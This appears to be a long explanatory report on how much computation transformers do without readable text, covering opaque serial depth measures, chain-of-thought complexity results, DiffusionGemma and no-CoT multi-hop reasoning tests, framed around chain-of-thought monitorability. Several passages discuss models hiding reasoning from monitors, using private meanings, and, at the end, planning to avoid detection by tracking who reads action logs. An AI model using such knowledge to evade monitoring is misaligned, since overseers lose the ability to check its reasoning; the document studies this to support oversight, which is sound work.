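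Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%, and writes "left". Layer 1 at the next position receives the same input as if the model had been certain, because the token doesn't include the runner-up, the model's confidence or the intermediate results behind the choice. Traces of these remain in the stored keys and values, but only the upper layers can read them.

How much this loss matters depends on what the next step needs. One token, at about 17 bits, is enough to name a node in a graph of 100,000. A chess position stored in 256 bits takes at least 16 tokens, and a set of rough preferences among 50 plans could take many more. Some newer designs avoid the loss by feeding the vector itself back in instead of a token, but then people can't read that step.

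### Preparing for later words

Because later positions can use what earlier ones computed, a model might benefit from working things out before it needs them. Researchers had found that a model's activations partly predict tokens beyond the next one, and Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested two explanations for this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In the first, pre-caching, the model computes features it doesn't need for the current token because they will help with later ones. In the second, breadcrumbs, the features that help with the current token also happen to help with later ones.

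Ordinary training encourages pre-caching, because an error at a later token also changes how the network computes the earlier columns. Wu and colleagues trained networks without this part of the training signal, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the networks performed. They first tested a two-layer network on an artificial task in which each position receives a random number x. The network usually has to repeat x, but at randomly chosen positions it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers instead.

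The normally trained network computed the sine of each number as it arrived, then added the stored results when it needed their sum. When 30% of positions required the sum, its error was 0.003. The myopic network's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero.

On ordinary text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter network with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, reached a prediction loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. When it could not use earlier positions at all, the loss was 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier positions therefore came from breadcrumbs. The gap between normal and myopic training widened in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size Wu and colleagues tested. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs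 explanation. In Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting the next few tokens than features that served the immediate prediction.

These averages could hide planning that matters only at a few points, such as the end of a line of verse. In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active inside the model at the break between the lines. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic's researchers altered the representation of the planned word, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

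Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. In one test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", where it must write "an" before "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they tested, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" reliably. Suppressing the features that represent "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models found a rhyme more than half the time but seldom fitted the rest of the line to it.

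*What's the plan?* (2026) reports both effects in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The experiments produced them by steering, which means changing a model's activations to push it towards a chosen word. This is good evidence that the models can build towards a target, but weaker evidence that they often set one without steering. The task a model is trained on also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that in models trained on an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output mostly concerned the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths it held much more information about later ones.

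None of this preparation lengthens the chain of steps. In the sine task, a wide enough network could compute all ten sines at once in layer 2. Pre-caching spreads them over ten columns in layer 1, so it replaces width in one column with work in several. Similarly, if Claude has settled on "rabbit" by layer 30 at the line break, later columns can use the plan only from layer 31 upwards. A little of the plan can return to layer 1 through the text, for example if it leads the model to write "starving" before "rabbit".

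### Shuffling five objects

Written steps can make a large difference when, for example, the prompt lists shuffles to apply one after another to a row of five objects, A to E.

| Shuffle | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and second | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and fifth | E D A C B |
| Reverse the row | B C A D E |

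In each pass, a model that writes down the row after every shuffle only has to find the latest row and the next shuffle, then apply the shuffle to the row. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers are enough for this. Only 120 rows are possible, so each could have its own token, and 500 shuffles would take 500 tokens.

Without written steps, the network has to join the shuffles in pairs, as described earlier. That takes 41 layers for 500 shuffles, and 60 layers are enough for 8,192. Composing shuffles of five objects is complete for NC1, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. With four or fewer objects, the shuffles have a simpler algebraic structure, and a fixed number of layers can handle any list.

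Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-object task. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. When the networks wrote out the intermediate results and read them back, they solved the task, even with few layers. Worked steps also give a network more to learn from, so as a control, Li and colleagues trained networks to output the same intermediate results at earlier positions without ever receiving them as input. These networks still couldn't do the task well, so the gain must have come largely from reading the results back in.

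### From no written steps to P

Which problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve depends on how the number of steps it writes grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out most of this relationship in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
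| About n | Any task that needs only a fixed number of states, such as the shuffles, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| About n² | Also reachability in graphs with one-way edges |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The results assume that the precision of the numbers grows as log n, and the constructions use a slightly idealised form of attention.

Writing a few tokens doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0, because a circuit can check every possible text in parallel. Suppose the model writes ten tokens, each of them 0 or 1. For each of the 1,024 possible texts, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after those before it. These checks can run in parallel because each candidate text is already complete. Exactly one text passes. With about log n tokens from a small vocabulary, where n is the input length, the number of texts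 is polynomial, so the circuit stays in TC0. With 1,000 binary tokens, it would have to check 2^1000 texts. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown only that problems solvable with about log n tokens lie in L. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is among the papers that tightened this to TC0.

To show that polynomially many steps reach all of P, Merrill and Sabharwal simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols and a head that, at each step, reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. The transformer can't store the tape, but it can write one token per step that records the machine's state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how it recovers the symbol under the head:

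1. It adds up all the moves so far to find where the head is.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place.
3. It looks up the symbol written at that step.

For example, if a Turing machine's head starts at cell 0, moves right twice and then left once, it ends at cell 1. It was last there at step 2, so the second written token holds that cell's current symbol. Each lookup takes a constant number of layers, and the written text replaces the tape. Conversely, an ordinary program can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time, so a transformer can't solve problems outside P unless the number of written steps grows faster than any power of n.

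Li and colleagues use a more direct construction, in which each written token gives the output of one gate in a circuit. The model reads each gate's inputs from the text and writes its output, so a circuit of 10,000 gates takes 10,000 tokens, however deep it is. At one token per step, a computation that takes n² steps on a prompt of n tokens requires writing a million tokens for a 1,000-token prompt.

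*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that if the number of written steps grows at least as fast as the input length n, raising that number to a slightly higher power lets a model solve strictly more problems. For example, n^1.01 steps can solve problems that no constant multiple of n steps can. If n^1.01 steps were no better than n, adding blank characters to the inputs would show that n^1.02 steps are no better than n^1.01. Repeating this argument would eventually contradict a classical theorem that programs can solve more problems when they have much more time.

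But longer texts add total computation as well as serial depth, and this proof relies on total time, so it doesn't establish that the extra depth is what helps. The shuffles are better evidence that depth helps, because solving them takes very little total computation. However, the proof that they can't be solved without written steps still assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1.

### Search carried out in text

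Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before they answer, and their writing often has the form of a search. Suppose a model has to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. It might write that 8 + 8 = 16 and 16 + 7 = 23, then note that 23 and 4 cannot give 24. It might then start over and try 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24.

In each line it writes, the model proposes, checks or abandons a step, which takes only a short calculation. Failed attempts stay in the text, so later passes can avoid repeating them. The depth cap applies to each pass, but the search can continue for as long as the model keeps writing. The depth argument therefore doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer spread over many passes.

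The amount of text a search needs depends partly on how attention works. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a lower bound for networks with hard attention, in which each head picks out a single position. These networks need at least on the order of E log V written tokens to decide whether one node can be reached from another in a graph with E one-way edges, V nodes and no cycles. The depth-first search of Ma and Sojoudi needs at most about two tokens per node, even in graphs with many more edges than nodes. It can be shorter because each token names a whole node and its attention weighs many edges at once, but this requires a wider network.

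Training may still fail to produce such a search. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether two marked nodes were connected in a graph with one cycle or two, a version of the earlier task where a short stretch of the graph doesn't help determine the answer. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn this within 100,000 training steps once the graphs reached 14 nodes. For a variant with three cycles, Abbe and colleagues proved that giving a network room to write doesn't help if its training doesn't guide what it writes. Networks trained on suitable intermediate steps did learn such tasks.

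That proof concerns an idealised network that starts from random weights. A reasoning model starts from a language model that has already learned from human text, including many worked solutions. Its developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce writing that leads to correct answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, on a task of following chains in a graph, rewards for the final answer alone can teach a transformer to reason in steps, but only with suitable training data.

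Korbak and colleagues see an opportunity for oversight because transformers have to write out long chains of reasoning. They argue that a transformer must use its writing as working memory for hard enough tasks, and that people can usually understand this writing because the model first learned to write from human text. They acknowledge that neither claim is guaranteed to hold for future models, which could come to use words with private meanings or write down only the harmless part of their reasoning.

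Part of the search also stays inside each pass. In the number puzzle, the text shows which calculations the model tried, but the activations determine which one it tries first. A model that chooses better might start with 8 ÷ 8 and write no failed attempts. As a model gets better at choosing within a pass, its written search can become shorter and reveal less about the alternatives it rejected.

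## Measuring the computation between readable steps

The number of layers is a poor measure of how much a model can compute between one readable token and the next, partly because designers divide networks into layers differently. One designer may count a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, as a separate layer, while another treats it as part of the attention stage. An attention stage also contains a longer chain of operations than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count elementary operations instead of layers, including only those between points that people can read. They call the result opaque serial depth.

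### Gates, size and readable nodes

Their definition treats a network as a circuit like those described earlier, except that each wire carries a number of fixed precision instead of a single bit. It permits two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers using an operation whose result doesn't depend on grouping, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function built from smooth pieces to one number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without such a restriction, a single gate could compute a whole layer, and depth would not be a meaningful measure of step-by-step computation.

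The depth of a network is then the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, even if that circuit uses shortcuts the network's own code doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out a lookup table for the whole network by requiring the circuit's size to be polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. With two-input gates, such a table needs about n rounds to combine its 2^n rows, where n is the size of the input. A network that reasoned for a very long time without writing could be deeper than that, so allowing the table would make its measured depth too low. The size limit hardly matters for current transformers. At full length, the smallest Gemma 3 model they studied takes in about 38 million numbers, so a table would be far deeper than the network.

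The last step is to mark the nodes that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt and every token the model writes. Each readable node has a shallowest circuit that computes it from earlier readable nodes, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest of these circuits. A model that writes 10,000 tokens is no deeper by this measure than its deepest single pass, because every chain of unreadable steps ends at a token.

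Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible. But any circuit that computes the same function as the network gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and all the figures below are upper bounds.

### From nine steps to thousands

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part | Operations in a row | Depth |
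|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2) | 3 |

The total depth is 9. The four units in a layer compute in parallel, so they add to the depth only through the sums that combine their outputs. If each hidden layer had 4,096 units instead of four, each of those sums would take 12 rounds instead of two, and the depth would rise only to 29.

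The same accounting gives Gemma 3 1B a total depth of 4,490 at its maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. In 22 of its 26 layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum length. Looking up the input vectors, applying a final normalisation and scoring the vocabulary add the remaining 48.

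| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth, and most of the increase in depth comes from the additional layers.

Because these calculations take hours by hand, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does them in seconds from a model's code. It overestimates the Gemma 3 figures by about 28% because it follows the code too literally. For example, it may count adding a constant after a long sum as a separate step, when the constant could be one more term in the sum. They also ran the program on a model with experts and got a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that experts probably reduce depth, but the comparison is weak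 because the model with experts had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and its text was only 512 tokens long.

### Designs with longer hidden chains

The measure is most useful for comparing designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values in each vector, and R the number of reasoning steps that people can't read.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
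|---|---|
| Transformer with readable chain of thought | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which hands a state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous chain of thought, which feeds vectors back in place of tokens | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | No limit set by L, T and D |

In a recurrent network, a chain can move to the right within a row of the grid described earlier, so with 60 layers and 10,000 tokens the chain can make about 10,060 moves, compared with 60 in a transformer. A model with persistent memory can retrieve an item, work on it and store it again, so the chain can grow every time someone uses the model.

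The row for recurrent networks describes the general case, although some recurrences can be computed in fewer serial steps. Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, usually updates its state one token at a time, but another method computes the same states in parallel. Redwood Research therefore regards Mamba models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers.

### Which tokens count as readable

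All these figures depend on which nodes count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to decide. One is to test whether someone who has only the node's contents can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at how the node was trained. If it was trained mainly to imitate human writing, its contents should mean roughly what a human reader would expect. Reinforcement learning on hard problems weakens this argument because it also rewards text for being useful to the model. But they think pretraining (the initial training on human text) still has the stronger influence.

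Redwood Research turned the second approach into a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. Under this rule, a token is rooted in natural language if it meets four conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible values are limited to tokens that acquired their meanings in this way, or that have a fixed meaning people understand, such as "end of text". This excludes vectors and newly invented symbols.
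- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.
- Training does not send error signals back through the token to the computation that produced it, since these could gradually turn the token into a private code.

The fourth condition mostly follows from the others, but Redwood Research considers it important enough to list separately. The rule is deliberately permissive. If reinforcement learning garbles a model's reasoning, the tokens still count, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

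The two groups also disagree about designs that feed back a blend of several likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Redwood Research would not, because pretraining did not include such blends.

### A formula for depth

Redwood Research's measure, NLS depth, also uses a different kind of circuit. A gate can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10^26 gates. This fixed limit replaces the polynomial one, which is precise only for a family of ever larger networks. The count is lower because each gate can do more. For example, one gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and apply ReLU, which takes three steps under the other definition. With this and similar reductions, Redwood Research bounds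 Gemma 3 1B at 1,954 instead of 4,490. Figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable, which is one reason why Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, computed in the same way.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the approximate depth is

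L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

The four copies of log₂ d come from four long sums in each layer. The first forms the queries, keys and values, the second combines the outputs of the attention heads, and the last two lead into and out of the feed-forward stage. The log₂ S comes from attention's weighted sum over the text, and the 17 covers shorter operations. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed result.

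A model with 60 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, processing a text of a million tokens, has a depth of 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Doubling the vector size adds 240, doubling the length of the text adds 60, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,100. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, its depth is still 5,100, even if it also exchanges text with other agents or stores written notes. If it instead reasons through 10,000 latent steps, feeding its internal state back in each time, its depth is 51 million. Writing text alongside these steps would not reduce the depth, because the chain through the internal states would still exist.

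### Slow growth and two exceptions

None of the open chain-of-thought models that Redwood Research surveyed has a depth above 17,000, so even this medium-sized model with latent reasoning would be about 3,000 times deeper than any of them. Open models' depth grows slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so a model that uses 16 times as many parameters is only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and developers keep dividing it between model size and training data as standard scaling rules recommend, Redwood Research expects depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

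Two models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have much more serial depth per layer than the rest. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that carries a running state from token to token. As with Mamba, a parallel method can compute this state without processing the tokens one by one, so the depth does not grow in proportion to the length of the text. The depth is still greater than in a standard transformer. Redwood Research finds this increase somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if it came from adding layers.

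Redwood Research attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in its own definition. The model runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers, twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't carry out any reasoning worth worrying about. A better measure might give less weight to chains that involve very little computation.

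This explanation seems incomplete. When Redwood Research left the algorithm out, the longest remaining chain was only 25% shorter. The original chain had at least 12,200 steps, so more than 9,000 remain, but the formula gives only 5,000 to 6,000 for a standard 61-layer transformer of similar size. Either other parts of the model are also unusually deep, or the circuit used to bound them is deeper than it needs to be.

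### DiffusionGemma

The choice of readable nodes matters most for DiffusionGemma, a model that Google DeepMind built from its Gemma 4 26B A4B. It produces text in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens, and the model revises all of them together up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

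*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the model's serial depth with and without the assumption that people can read its intermediate states.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

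The ratios are more informative than the figures, which are inflated because Engels and colleagues used the automatic program. It counts a sorting step that sends tokens to the right experts, though this step only makes the software faster and adds no real depth. The inflation helps explain why Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without experts, gets only 13,750. The higher ratio also assumes all 48 revisions, whereas the model usually stops after 12 to 16. Each revision adds about 12,400 to the bound, so in normal use the depth would be about eight to ten times that of Gemma 4.

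To test whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information in them. At each position they kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. They then examined the tokens they had kept in responses to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or closely resembled a token within ten positions of the same place in the finished text. The vectors therefore mostly encode predictions of the finished text.

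Some of these guesses affect the result but don't appear in it. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms, and only then replaced it. A reader would have to see the revisions to follow this. Even readable intermediate text may explain little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose text changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", which shows that the model changed its guess but not why.

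Redwood Research classifies DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because pretraining did not give its vectors a clear human meaning. It expects such vectors to become harder to interpret as models grow. Engels and colleagues warn that their result may depend on how Google trained this model, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors opaque. The lower ratio is reasonable for the model they tested, but a developer deciding whether to build a larger one can't rely on it, because the tests can only be run on a finished model.

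### Depth available and depth used

A bound on depth limits how many steps a network can perform in sequence, but a trained network may perform far fewer. Adding a third layer to the path-finding networks of Ye and colleagues increased the available depth but didn't help them search further. Two models of equal depth can also differ in how much they work out without writing it down. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without written steps. Some changes of architecture also improved this unwritten reasoning. Developers can also train a model to fit several steps of its written reasoning into one pass, which leaves its depth unchanged but uses more of it.

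Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A group of agents exchanging activations instead of text might have about the same depth as one agent reasoning in latent steps for the same length of time, but perform far more hidden computation in total. Redwood Research suggests tracking that total separately, as the largest number of operations that any set of models performs without passing through readable tokens.

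## How much language models work out without writing

Theory gives an upper limit on how many steps fit into one forward pass, but it doesn't determine how hard a problem a trained model can solve in those steps. Researchers measure this by having a model answer questions immediately, without written reasoning.

One way to report the results is as a time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to do it. For example, if a model that has to answer immediately solves most problems that take a person two minutes, half of those that take five, and few of those that take fifteen, its no-writing time horizon is about five minutes.

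### From six minutes to forty

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write down hard reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and the text in which it plans them. The monitor can't read reasoning that the other model doesn't write down.

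Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems in the institute's mathematics test that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, and they can't be converted into a number of steps inside the model. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, and a model that recognises the right approach immediately can skip them. The student also does calculations one after another that a network could do at the same time.

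Depth has changed much less than the time horizon. Redwood Research found that depth has grown slowly in open models. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Astra reportedly applies some layers more than once, so its design may still explain part of its lead (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

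Models still solve far more when they can write, as Greenblatt's tests on competition problems showed.

### Linking facts from memory

The steps in a competition problem are hard to count, so a time horizon is a poor measure of how long a chain of steps the model completed. Steps are easier to count in questions that link several facts. To name the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model needs two steps, or hops. It has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

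A correct answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops. To work out which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model is meant to go through 1984 and Los Angeles, but it might answer "the United States" just because her name and that country often appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in the training text (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, 2025).

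Testing models on invented facts rules out memorised answers more completely. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. For example, a model trained on the fact that an invented woman was born in Lisbon might name the river in her birthplace, because it had already learned that the Tagus flows through Lisbon.

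This may be because the second lookup has to happen in a higher layer than the first. The network may have stored a familiar fact at several depths after training on it in many contexts, while a fact learned in brief extra training may sit in only one range of layers. Tests with invented facts would then underestimate what a model can do with ordinary knowledge.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used real facts again and tried to prevent shortcuts in other ways. The questions connect largely unrelated subjects, such as a poet's age at death and the order in which US states joined the union. No question uses the same type of link twice. Each type has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", since a model may treat this as another name for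 Andrew Johnson, which would remove a hop.

One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the nth state to join the US, where n is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | at or near chance |
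| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | at or near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | at or near chance |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of Gemini's reply to push it straight to an answer, and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the service showing it, which would make its scores too high.

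Gemini's accuracy falls by a little over two fifths between two hops and three. If it fell by the same proportion again at four hops, Gemini would still answer about 19% of those questions correctly, well above chance. The actual drop is sharper, as one would expect if the model had too few layers to complete the chain. The drop could also occur because many of the four-hop questions require obscure facts, such as the day of the month on which an Oscar winner was born.

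Claude Opus 4.5 can often follow four hops when it doesn't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt gave it tables that listed every possible answer for each hop, so that it only had to match entries. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model was perfect on two and three hops and right more than 75% of the time on four. Sanford and colleagues proved that a network can follow four such hops in four layers. Recalling each fact from the weights probably takes several layers, because the network has to assemble a name from its tokens before it can retrieve anything about what it refers to. The same number of hops can therefore require very different numbers of layers.

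### Adding facts and then using the sum

Some questions need several facts that a model can recall at once instead of one after another. One example is adding uranium's atomic number (92) to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (76). In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and chose this sum as a test for 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts.

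Gao's harder test was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt then wrote larger sets of both types of question.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
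| What is the sum of two facts? | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Which element has that sum as its atomic number? | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The two sets draw on similar facts, except that the harder one leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts. Naming an element from its number should be easy for either model. The second question is hard because the lookup can't begin until the addition is finished. This is some of the clearest evidence that large models are limited in how many steps they can do in sequence, and that they can do a good deal more work in parallel.

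Parallel recall has limits too. When Greenblatt tested longer sums, the models did better at adding a given number of facts than at following a chain with the same number of hops, but by a smaller margin than Greenblatt had expected. Each extra fact uses some of the network's capacity even when it adds no hop, and a long sum needs several additions.

### Better prediction brings better unwritten reasoning

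Wang and colleagues, whose OpenAI study linked unwritten reasoning to better text prediction, measured prediction by the base model's perplexity. The base model is the network after pretraining, before its developers train it to be an assistant. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

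A likely reason is that human text leaves out most of the work behind it. When a textbook prints "17 × 24 = 408", a model in pretraining has to predict the result right after the equals sign, and when a proof skips three lines of algebra, the model has to predict the line that follows them. Any computation in the forward pass that improves these predictions lowers perplexity, so pretraining rewards unwritten reasoning even when no developer intends it.

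Wang and colleagues link reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data to a different property, how much a model can control the content of its written reasoning. They treat both properties as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, and expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as developers scale up. draganover collects evidence for the same conclusion and wants every leading developer to publish how its models' no-writing time horizons vary with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

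The link with perplexity doesn't show what changed inside the models. A base model can predict better because it has more parameters, more or better training data, or a better architecture, and each could help unwritten reasoning differently. Newer models are not always better at unwritten reasoning. Opus 4 outscored the later Opus 4.5 on linked facts.

### How ability can grow faster than depth

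A model could get better at questions like the one about Pushkin and the state flower without additional layers. If a 45-layer network has the number 37 ready by layer 15 instead of layer 30, it may have twice as many layers left for the other two lookups. Training could also store the facts about states at several depths, so that the network can use the number whenever it is ready.

A model could also save a hop by storing related facts together. If it has stored "Nebraska, 37th state, goldenrod" as one unit, it can go directly from the number to the flower. Alternatively, a wider layer might both assemble a name and retrieve a fact about it, where a narrower network needs two layers. This would help with any name, whereas the stored unit helps only with Nebraska.

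Finally, the model could do more work in parallel. While some positions retrieve Pushkin's age, others could look up the flowers of many numbered states. Once the model has the age, a single lookup in that list would give the answer. This takes more total work but fewer sequential steps, as when a network joins stretches of a path.

Filler adds positions but no sequential steps, yet it raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Parallel work must therefore account for some of what these models can do, even on questions that look purely serial. It may shorten the chain, as just described, or only make each recall more reliable.

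The evidence about stored knowledge is weaker. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% on facts that Greenblatt judged to be better known, so how easily a model retrieves a fact can matter as much as the number of hops. Gemini's score fell from 60% to 53% on the same facts. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that Gemini has memorised obscure award winners unusually well. The precautions against shortcuts make it unlikely that the models had memorised whole answers, but they can't rule out memorised answers to part of a chain. Shortcuts are harder to prevent in competition mathematics, because a trick from an old problem may solve a new one, so Astra's result on 40-minute problems could depend heavily on stored methods.

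None of these results shows whether newer models make better use of their layers or take larger steps in each one. Researchers could find out by probing two generations of models with the same number of layers for intermediate results such as 37 and Nebraska. If the newer model takes fewer layers to get from one result to the next, its steps are larger. If the gaps are the same but the first result appears in an earlier layer, it is making better use of its layers.

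### What one pass can settle

These results weaken any argument that a fixed number of layers limits internal search to a fixed level of difficulty. A cap on depth limits how many times a network can propose something, evaluate it and try again within a pass, but not how good the proposals are. Suppose a search needs six rounds of ten layers each, which fills a 60-layer network. If training improves the network's first guesses so much that searches take a third as many rounds, the same layers can handle a problem that used to need eighteen rounds, and from outside the model would seem three times as deep.

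The cap still matters when each step depends on a detail that the model couldn't have prepared for. A plan to avoid detection might depend on which program records an action, who reads that record and when. Greenblatt's results suggest that a model would have trouble linking four such details from memory in one pass, but much less trouble if they were all in its prompt, as they would be for an AI agent that had just read them in a company's documents.

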